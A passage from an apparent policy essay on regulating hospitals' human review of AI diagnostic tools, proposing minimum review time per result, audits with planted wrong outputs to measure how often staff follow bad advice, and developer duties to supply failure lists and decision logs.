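The wording on time should be the most precise, because hospitals are most tempted to cut time. In the example at the start of this section, the duty might read, "The hospital shall schedule at least three minutes for each result that a radiologist must check, and shall keep records showing that it did so." The hospital with 100 results a day would have to provide five hours instead of two. It could hire more staff, use the tool on fewer scans, or apply to the regulator to drop the check for outputs where tests show that checking does no good, but it could not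 leave the schedule unchanged and blame the radiologist.

A minimum time can still become a formality, since a doctor can leave a scan open without looking at it. The duty therefore also needs a measure of results. For example, the regulator could fail a hospital whose staff follow more than 20 of 50 wrong outputs planted in a test. A hospital whose staff follow 30% of wrong advice in the long run would fail about 5% of the time, and one whose staff follow 50% would pass about 10% of the time, so a failed test would justify a closer inspection but not an automatic fine. The regulator would also need to limit how often staff reject correct advice.

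A regulator would start with guesses, and the exact numbers would have to come from trials with each kind of tool. They would also differ by risk. A tool that clears cancer scans might need all of these requirements, but they are unnecessary for software that sorts appointment letters. The developer's duty is to supply what the hospital can't produce alone: a list of known failures for each version, realistic wrong outputs for the tests, and logs of what the tool recommended and when the doctor decided.
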